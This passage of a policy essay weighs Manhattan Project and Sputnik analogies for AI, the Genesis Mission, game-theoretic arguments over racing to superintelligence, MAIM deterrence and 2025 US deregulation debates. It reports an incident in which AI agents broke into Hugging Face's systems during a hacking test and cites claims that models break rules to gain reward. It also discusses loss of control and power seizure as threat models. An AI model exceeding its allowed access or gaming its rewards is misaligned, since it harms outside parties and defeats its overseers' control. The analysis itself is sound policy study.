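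The Allies did not learn that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb until November 1944, when an American intelligence team entered Strasbourg and found German physicists' papers. An article on the website Common Dreams, which opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, correctly argues that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the wartime project gathered pace. But Roosevelt's advisers could not have known this in 1942, and a reasonable person might have started the project on the evidence they had.

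The project is harder to defend after November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed. According to Wellerstein, the project had begun as a way to deter Germany, and as it grew, people came to assume that the military would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any. The target changed from Germany to Japan. Nobody had decided in advance what the project should do if the original reason for it disappeared, and fewer than a dozen people had any say in the matter.

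Several writers see the same error in American fears of China. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win the race if the United States slows down misread Chinese capabilities. The comparison with Germany is imperfect, because Chinese companies make good models and China is a closer rival than Germany ever was. Anyone can also test China's open models, whereas the Allies had almost no evidence about German progress. The comparison fits better with the claim that the Chinese government has a crash programme to build AGI, for which there is little public evidence. A government that acts on such a claim could avoid the mistake of 1944 by deciding beforehand what evidence would lead it to slow down.

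### One weapon or many uses

The Manhattan Project's factories had no purpose during the war except to make a weapon, whereas AI companies sell the same models to programmers, schools, hospitals and armies. A government could keep atomic bombs from the public without hurting the wider economy, but if it kept the best AI models from the public, it would lose most of their value.

Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piecemeal, people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid is a better comparison than the bomb for how AI spreads and who owns it, but a poor one for the danger AI poses. No power company ever sold a product that could break into a rival's computers on its own, and countries did not fear that the first to build a grid would dominate the others.

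Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy but finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anybody else's consent. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions if people misuse it. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. It breaks down, like the comparison of chips with uranium, once a company releases a model to the public. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs more time to deal with the risks, which is nearly the opposite of what Wright wanted the comparison to convey.

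Even Martin and Halina accept that AI development resembles the Manhattan Project in one way. The project built a device but had little influence on what happened afterwards. In June 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government, in the Franck Report, not to use the bomb as a weapon, and predicted much of the arms race that followed. The government used it anyway. Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have as little control over their inventions. Today's researchers have somewhat more power, because they can resign and join a competitor or speak publicly, neither of which was possible at Los Alamos. But the people who run the companies still make the decisions, and a government takeover would give researchers even less say.

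### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the White House's announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names the Apollo Program as the inspiration instead.

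The order is about using AI in science. It puts the energy secretary in charge of building a shared platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of an experiment. He had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and computer chips, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) said the overall aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

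By late 2026 the Genesis Mission had produced a platform and many small grants. On 22 July the department chose its first 278 projects, of which universities led 168 and national laboratories 87, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest was a three-year, $60 million effort to make nuclear power stations quicker to build and cheaper to run. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They include a computer simulation of a fusion machine, a larger database of RNA structures, and a system for managing underground heat reservoirs. The department now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but the projects apply AI to particular scientific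 problems, and none of those three is an attempt to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

The Genesis Mission's funding is modest and uncertain. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing power and access to models, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). But much of the federal money is not new. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while the White House expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

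The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, less than half the request. "We are limited by funding", Gil told Wilkinson. He described Congress as his highest priority and gives its members demonstrations. In 1942, by contrast, Bush kept the bomb away from Congress and got five times the money he had first mentioned. The $5 billion in federal commitments is less than 0.02 percent of annual US output.

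Genesis also differs from the Manhattan Project in most other ways. It has many goals instead of one, and people could argue for years about whether scientific productivity had doubled. It works in public with hundreds of universities and companies. Its projects are mostly civilian, although the laboratories that design nuclear weapons also take part. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post argues that the arrangement shows the state retreating from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant". That fairly describes the AI models, many of which belong to the companies, but it is too harsh overall because the government still owns the laboratories, the supercomputers and much of the data.

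The strongest connection to the Manhattan Project is that the Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of it, as the order notes, although the government is now asking them to do something different. In 2013 Wellerstein had suggested a better model, the Human Genome Project, in which government laboratories, universities and companies worked for years on tools that other researchers could use. The aim of Genesis is similar, but a comparison to the genome project does not suggest a race or a war.

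### What a loose comparison can still do

Hatz would not abandon the comparison over this many differences, because an analogy can supply concepts and warnings without a close likeness, and some researchers learn from the differences themselves. Many have asked, for example, whether the world needs an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Most conclude that nobody could simply copy the agency, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Working out why inspecting software would fail led several of them to propose that inspectors monitor chips instead, which they can at least find and count.

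Nuclear history also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr took proposals for international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt before anyone had tested a bomb. He failed, but people who now suggest international control of the most powerful AI can point out that serious people once considered something equally drastic. In another case Hatz reviews, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more each side had to reveal to share it, and the more trust they needed. This finding is useful for rivals considering whether to share AI safety methods, even though those methods would be quite different from nuclear ones.

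This defence applies to Ord's warning about leaks, Gibbons's warning about concentrated power, and the Genesis order's wording, if the order's comparison means only "urgency and ambition". It does not apply to the commission, which wanted the government to repeat what had worked in the 1940s and so needed the same conditions to hold. Wright's slogan is harder to classify because it contains no recommendation. He was right about the scale and industrial character of the AI effort, but it belongs mostly to shareholders, unlike the original Manhattan Project, which belonged to the government.

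## Whether the comparison supports a race to superintelligence

Suppose that AI development did resemble the Manhattan Project closely enough to guide policy. It still would not follow that the United States should try to build superintelligence before anyone else. People who think it should usually rely on three premises:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
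2. A rival will try to build it whatever the United States does.
3. The country that builds it first can control it.

The argument for a race is stronger for superintelligence than for AGI, which is what the US-China commission wrote about. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case it would not need to build it first.

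### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a race to superintelligence in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". A country that had it might be able to find and destroy a rival's missile submarines, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. The rival could then no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The advantage might also appear suddenly, because once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next, so a small lead might soon become a very large one.

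Aschenbrenner thought racing could also make AI safer. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He argued that a country well ahead of its rival could slow down at the most dangerous stage, spend that time on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

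Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but one of their examples shows why a careful government that doesn't underestimate the danger might still race. In the example, the United States could build superintelligence now and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would then either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States, and the US government considers these outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with national survival would build superintelligence, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance.

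Someone who cared about humanity as a whole might decide differently. When Manhattan Project scientists discussed whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending the human race. Few governments would make that choice, so the example is a serious argument for racing.

The history of the bomb gives the first premise only partial support. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building its own. Superintelligence would have to be more decisive than the bomb was. According to Katzke and Futerman, it would have to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could defeat a nuclear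 deterrent. Rendall and colleagues summarise his paper in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) as arguing that even superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures a nuclear power could take.

Others question how much it matters to be first. Jackson's RAND Corporation paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), compares AI competition to a marathon as well as a sprint. The winner of the marathon is the country that gains most from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that lost the sprint could therefore pull ahead later by coping better with that harm. This is plausible if AI improves gradually, but the country would have little chance to catch up if Aschenbrenner were right about a sudden leap.

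### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive, that governments understand this, and that governments want above all to survive. They find that three dangers follow from these assumptions, and that the dangers grow as the case for racing gets stronger.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have as much reason to fear an American project as Americans have to fear a Chinese one. They might attack its data centres while they still could. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack, and find a problem with each. If China had not noticed what superintelligence could do, it would have no reason to attack, but the United States would also have nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but its buildings, power use and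 staff would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win the race, it might see no need to attack, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

No rival sabotaged the Manhattan Project. Germany could not attack the factories in Tennessee, and the Soviet Union, an American ally until the end of the war, spied on the project and copied it. But the Allies did sabotage German nuclear research. In 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at a plant in Norway that made heavy water for it.

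Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it's hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. Their doubts also do little to support racing, because a Chinese government that thought superintelligence was science fiction would not attack an American project, but it wouldn't race to build its own either.

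The second danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer restrain an AI system that acts in ways they did not intend. A system able to defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman argue that the first premise also makes loss of control more likely. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very fast, and fast improvement would leave little time to check whether methods for controlling weaker systems still worked. The second step of this argument is less certain than the first, since a rapid advance might happen to produce a system that is easy to control. But a government in a race would have a strong incentive not to wait and find out.

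There is already some evidence against the premise that the first builder of superintelligence could control it. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards that training teaches them to seek. The agents were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI could still shut them down, but it is a bad sign that a leading company could not keep them inside a test.

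The third danger is to American democracy, which Americans who want to beat China often say they are defending against authoritarian rule. A few people in a company, a government project or the security services would control the superintelligence, which would give them the same advantage over other Americans that it gave the United States over other countries. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier. The atomic bomb never led to one, but a bomb is little use for governing a country. People seizing power in the past have needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to obey, whereas a superintelligence might do their work without objecting.

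Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" might address the danger of losing control, but only if the lead were long and the government were willing to use it to improve safety. China's best open models have stayed within months of the American frontier. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration, which says it wants "global AI dominance", cares whether superintelligence would share human goals. A lead would also do nothing to prevent war, and might make it more likely by frightening the country that was behind.

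*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven things an American national project would have to do: stay ahead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of the AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the project would have about a 48 percent chance of achieving all seven. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, but the calculation shows that a plan can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each step is likely to work.

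### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A race might be unavoidable even if it is dangerous. Supporters of racing often assume that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Katzke and Futerman argue that the countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back but races if it expects the other to race.

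The invented payoffs below show the difference. A higher number is better for the country that is choosing.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if there is no risk of losing control | 5 | 1 |
| Race, if there is such a risk | 3 | 1 |

If there is no risk of losing control, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

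Now suppose that the risk of losing control lowers the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but holding back is now the better reply to a rival that holds back. The choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will hold back:

- Holding back pays 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*.
- Racing pays 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.

Holding back is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/2. A government that is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back can expect a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.2 from racing. At 40 percent confidence, it can expect 1.6 from holding back and 1.8 from racing, so it should race.

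The risk of losing control would probably also lower the payoff from a two-sided race. If that payoff fell from 1 to 0.5, holding back would be better whenever *p* exceeded one third. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs appear to be 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a two-sided race and 0 for holding back alone, although their table swaps the 2 and the 0. With those payoffs, holding back would be better if the chance of the rival's restraint were above one in nine. The trust needed therefore varies greatly with payoffs that nobody can measure.

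A trust dilemma doesn't guarantee a good result either. Joint restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, and two frightened governments could easily end up racing. Restraint also depends on their leaders believing in the danger. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. For such officials, racing alone might still have a payoff of 5, and they would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

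### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) calculates how much governments would have to fear losing control before they stopped racing. It models two countries that each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, losing to the rival is worth 0. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both countries. Pausing first removes the winner's risk of causing one, but it slows the country down. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

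Take two equally capable countries and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A country that races alone raises its chance to about 82 percent, so it can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 from pausing. These are equal when *C* is about 1.6. A similar calculation for a country whose rival is racing gives about 8.9. The model therefore predicts three kinds of behaviour:

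- If *C* is below 1.6, both countries race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

If a government thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good, it is therefore in the trust dilemma. A government that feared human extinction would probably pause whatever its rival did. When one country is well ahead, the model also allows a fourth outcome, in which the leading country pauses for safety and the other races because it sees a chance to overtake.

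The boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a country's chance of winning. The model also makes pausing look easier than it would be. When both countries pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, slowly and with no risk. Nobody knows how to do that yet, and a government that expected a pause to last for decades might value it much less.

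Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite polls, warnings from scientists and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. Public concern does seem widespread, since 64 percent of Americans in one poll said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, most of the government actions they mention date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned that poll and campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it's safe.

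The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to that campaign, warning that an American ban would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. The warning is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but the model mostly concerns a pause by both countries.

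### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it could succeed only if rivals let it. They expect a rival that feared American domination to sabotage the project. They propose to turn this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

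Under MAIM, each country would watch its rivals' most advanced AI projects and tell them what it would not tolerate. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. If a rival went ahead anyway, the country would respond in stages, perhaps starting with a covert cyberattack and, if nothing else worked, ending with missile strikes on data centres. Companies would build those data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panicked.

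Despite their similar names, mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it finishes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

The most serious criticism is that countries can't see each other's progress well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better training method, citing R1 as progress that depended on methods. A government might mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence and attack it, or overlook a real breakthrough. If each side also expected the other to attack on suspicion, both would want to strike first. R1 is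 not an ideal example, since it surprised few specialists, but the missile gap supports the criticism. The mistaken belief in that gap lasted for years, even though missiles are much easier to count than new training methods are to detect.

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a determined country might ignore the threat, because halting its project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival destroy it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival governments.

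Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They point out that in most forecasts, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think sabotage could be useful even if it didn't stop a project, because a country that had to protect its data centres would have less money and time for research.

MAIM's proponents are right that spying and sabotage would be likely in a race to superintelligence, and that agreed limits would be better than none. They are less convincing about how to respond to a country that ignores those limits. They write that its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which presumably include the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

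Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and greater resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and fewer countries would attempt one. The idea comes from the Cold War, which became more stable once each side's nuclear forces could survive a first strike. This strategy is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable. Resilience would probably do more to discourage war, but it would also protect a reckless project from anyone who wanted to stop it.

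### The danger of talking about a race

If restraint depends on what each government expects the other to do, talk of a race can help cause one. Years before the commission's report, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the language of racing might encourage developers to neglect safety and might make conflict more likely, even if no race was under way.

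Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap.

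The public evidence on China's aims mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh, though Wu's announcement shows that at least one Chinese company is thinking about superintelligence. American policy hasn't always matched the rhetoric either. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government sure it was in a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

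The story's effect on China may matter more than whether it is true. In the worked example, a Chinese government that thought the United States had a 60 percent chance of holding back would hold back too. If American speeches about winning lowered its estimate to 40 percent, it would race and become the rival Americans had warned about. Rendall and colleagues fear this outcome. In 1942 the United States raced against a German bomb programme that barely existed, but its fear could not turn Germany into a serious rival, because Germany did not know about the American project.

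### Verification, cheating and trust

In a trust dilemma, China would have no reason to sign an agreement and then cheat, because it values keeping the agreement at 4 and secretly racing alone at 3. The common objection that it would cheat applies instead to a government that is confident it can control superintelligence and therefore still values racing alone at 5.

Even that government might comply if inspectors had a fair chance of catching it. Suppose that cheating is worth 5 if nobody notices, and 1 if the rival finds out and starts racing as well. If *q* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q* on average, or 5 − 4*q*. This is less than the 4 from complying if *q* is above one quarter. The numbers are again invented, and the calculation assumes that the rival finds out early enough to catch up. But it supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification doesn't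 have to be perfect.

Inspections are difficult because they have to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying without exposing its military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman agree that this difficulty probably rules out a treaty on AI in general, since armies and ordinary businesses use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because developing it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Countries could also keep the computers they train AI on separate from those their armed forces use.

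This may be too hopeful. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the building or to the chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Such an agreement would therefore probably only delay superintelligence, though the delay might be enough if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems.

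Katzke and Futerman also think that an agreement to stop would need little enforcement, because countries would comply out of fear of the consequences. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to stop without a reliable way to detect and block violations. Their view seems more realistic because governments change. A president who signed an agreement out of fear of losing control might have a successor who was more worried about China.

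Some steps, such as sharing safety research, require much less trust. Countries have a reason to share this research even while they compete, because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because some AI safety research also makes AI more capable, whereas these devices do not make weapons more powerful.

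Other steps depend on companies as well as governments. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that competition among American AI companies can't be controlled without an agreement between the United States and China, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026). He thinks the United States has left those companies largely unregulated because of its race with China. A country that restrained its own companies would also give its rival some reason to believe that it meant to hold back.

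## What the two analogies implied for AI regulation

Ferguson argues that the race with China has kept the United States from regulating its own AI companies. In 2025 many American politicians and executives argued that the United States should drop or avoid safety rules because the rules would let China overtake it. Some of them cited Sputnik. Other people cited it when they asked for public research money or tighter export controls, sometimes at the same hearing.

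### One hearing, three programmes

On 8 April 2025, a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Thierer (2025), a witness from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “DeepSeek”* that his "worst fears came true" when the "AI Sputnik moment happened". He wanted the government to give AI companies more freedom, and asked Congress to override or temporarily suspend almost 1,000 AI proposals then pending in states and cities. He wrote, "We won't beat China by copying China," and did not expect export controls or "industrial policy gimmicks" to work.

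The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Stevens (2025), also mentioned a "sputnik moment", but attributed the phrase to others. She said R1 did not show that China had surpassed the United States, then added "Yet." She saw the danger in the Trump administration's cuts to science. She had heard that the National Science Foundation might lose two-thirds of its budget, and concluded that "we are packing it up and going home". She also backed a bill to give the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, a basis in law. Of the three programmes, hers is closest to what Congress did in 1958.

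The third speaker, Tim Fist, rejected both the phrase and Thierer's conclusion. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he called the analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading", because DeepSeek's models were about eight months behind the best American ones, were free to download, and relied on American chips. That reliance gave the United States leverage, and Fist wanted to keep the export controls, which he considered the main obstacle to China matching American AI. According to the news site CyberScoop, Gregory Allen, another witness, asked where China's industry would be if the controls had never existed.

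Fist, who works at the research organisation Institute for Progress, also proposed a large public effort on interpretability, the study of how an AI model arrives at its outputs. He compared it to the Human Genome Project, which Wellerstein had preferred to the Manhattan Project as a model in 2013. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in *Politico* for "a Manhattan Project for AI Safety", in which the leading companies would share their plans in confidence and test dangerous models in secure government data centres.

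A government could easily combine public research with export controls, as Fist wanted, but it could not follow Thierer and also do what Fist and Stevens asked. They disagreed about whether the United States had become strong through commercial freedom, public science, or control of technology that rivals need. R1 provided very little evidence on that question, so the Sputnik comparison could not settle it.

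### Rampell's essay

The clearest use of Sputnik to argue for fewer rules comes from Andreessen's own firm. Five days after Andreessen's post, his colleague Rampell (2025) published *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, which opens with the satellite and the American response. Rampell wrote that the federal government "launched an expensive crash program", which turned a laggard into a "unified, fast-moving behemoth" and put people on the Moon. But he proposes no crash programme for 2025. He concludes that to win the AI race, the United States must "embrace open innovation" and encourage entrepreneurs "with low regulatory burdens".

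Rampell calls the Sputnik analogy "a bit imprecise" and lists differences that could connect it to light regulation. A team whose rocket explodes needs a year to build another, whereas anyone can copy software instantly, and small teams can achieve a lot with it. These differences may mean that the country needed the state for rockets but needs only startups for AI. That argument is respectable, but it bases the case for light regulation on how AI differs from rockets and uses the history of Sputnik only to support the urgency.

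Other differences on Rampell's list count against that conclusion. He writes that AI models are "black boxes" nobody can fully explain, that they may become the source of almost all the information people consume, and that an adversary who controlled them could subtly distort the truth. These might well be reasons for the government to inspect AI models more closely than it inspected rockets, but Rampell worries only about Chinese control of the models.

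He also misdescribes the rules he wanted to remove, saying that President Biden's executive order on AI sought to "bar open source". The order required companies to report very large training runs to the government and asked the Commerce Department to study the risks of open-weight models. In July 2024 the department recommended against restricting these models.

Rampell's main evidence that regulation is harmful comes from China, where he says the number of new startups fell from 51,302 in 2018 to around 260 in 2024 because of "regulatory overreach" and Xi Jinping's hostility to business. Yet DeepSeek, whose success prompted the essay, was founded in 2023, near the bottom of that decline. It is a puzzling exception if Chinese rules are as stifling as he says.

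### From Paris to the Action Plan

The race argument predated R1, but the model gave its supporters a timely example. On 27 January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, posted that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's order, which had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". He added that China obviously would not.

He was wrong about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that collects many such statements, points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed their assessment.

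On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance.

In February the White House also asked for advice on an AI action plan. OpenAI's submission, dated 13 March, argued for fewer rules by citing competition from "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It warned that state laws might impose "burdensome compliance requirements" and weaken national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also endorsed American dominance, but it used the rivalry with China to argue that federal agencies should be able to test any powerful AI system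 quickly.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on 8 May to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). In a statement quoted by Abiri, Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

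OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of four executives who testified at the May hearing. In 2023 he had suggested to the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. In the introduction to *Transcript* (2025), published by Tech Policy Press, Lima-Strong writes that Altman and the others urged a hands-off approach, and calls this a notable shift for some of them. Altman still told the senators that "there need to be some guardrails".

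Two weeks later, on 22 May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without this moratorium. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed it, evidently because they cared more about their states' power to make laws than about losing to China.

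The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July. The introduction compares the AI race to the space race with the words "Just like we won the space race". The plan directs agencies to remove rules that hold back AI and to consider a state's AI rules when they award funding. It also calls for tighter enforcement of chip controls and for government investment in interpretability research. The plan therefore includes all three programmes from the April hearing, with deregulation first.

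### Who named Sputnik or the Manhattan Project

Explicit uses of either analogy were rare in these debates. Most speakers talked only about a race. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record of Cruz's hearing, neither "Sputnik" nor "Manhattan Project" appears in the opening statements or the first rounds of questions. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, came closest to using the analogies. He recalled that the country had won the nuclear race through "a massive government effort" with universities, and the space race after the Soviets had launched the first satellite. Like Rampell, he moved within a few sentences from the history of public programmes to a request for private freedom, telling the executives that they needed the government's support but also needed it "to stay out of your way".

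Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation" at a hearing, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) records the hearing's title as "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" and its date as 25 June.

| Speaker | Hearing | Comparison | What the speaker wanted |
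|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | House, April 2025 | Sputnik | Fewer state rules, no reliance on export controls |
| Stevens | House, April 2025 | Sputnik, as other people's phrase | Research money and a testing institute |
| Fist | House, April 2025 | Sputnik, which he thought misleading | Export controls and public safety research |
| Cruz | Senate, May 2025 | The internet of the 1990s | Light regulation |
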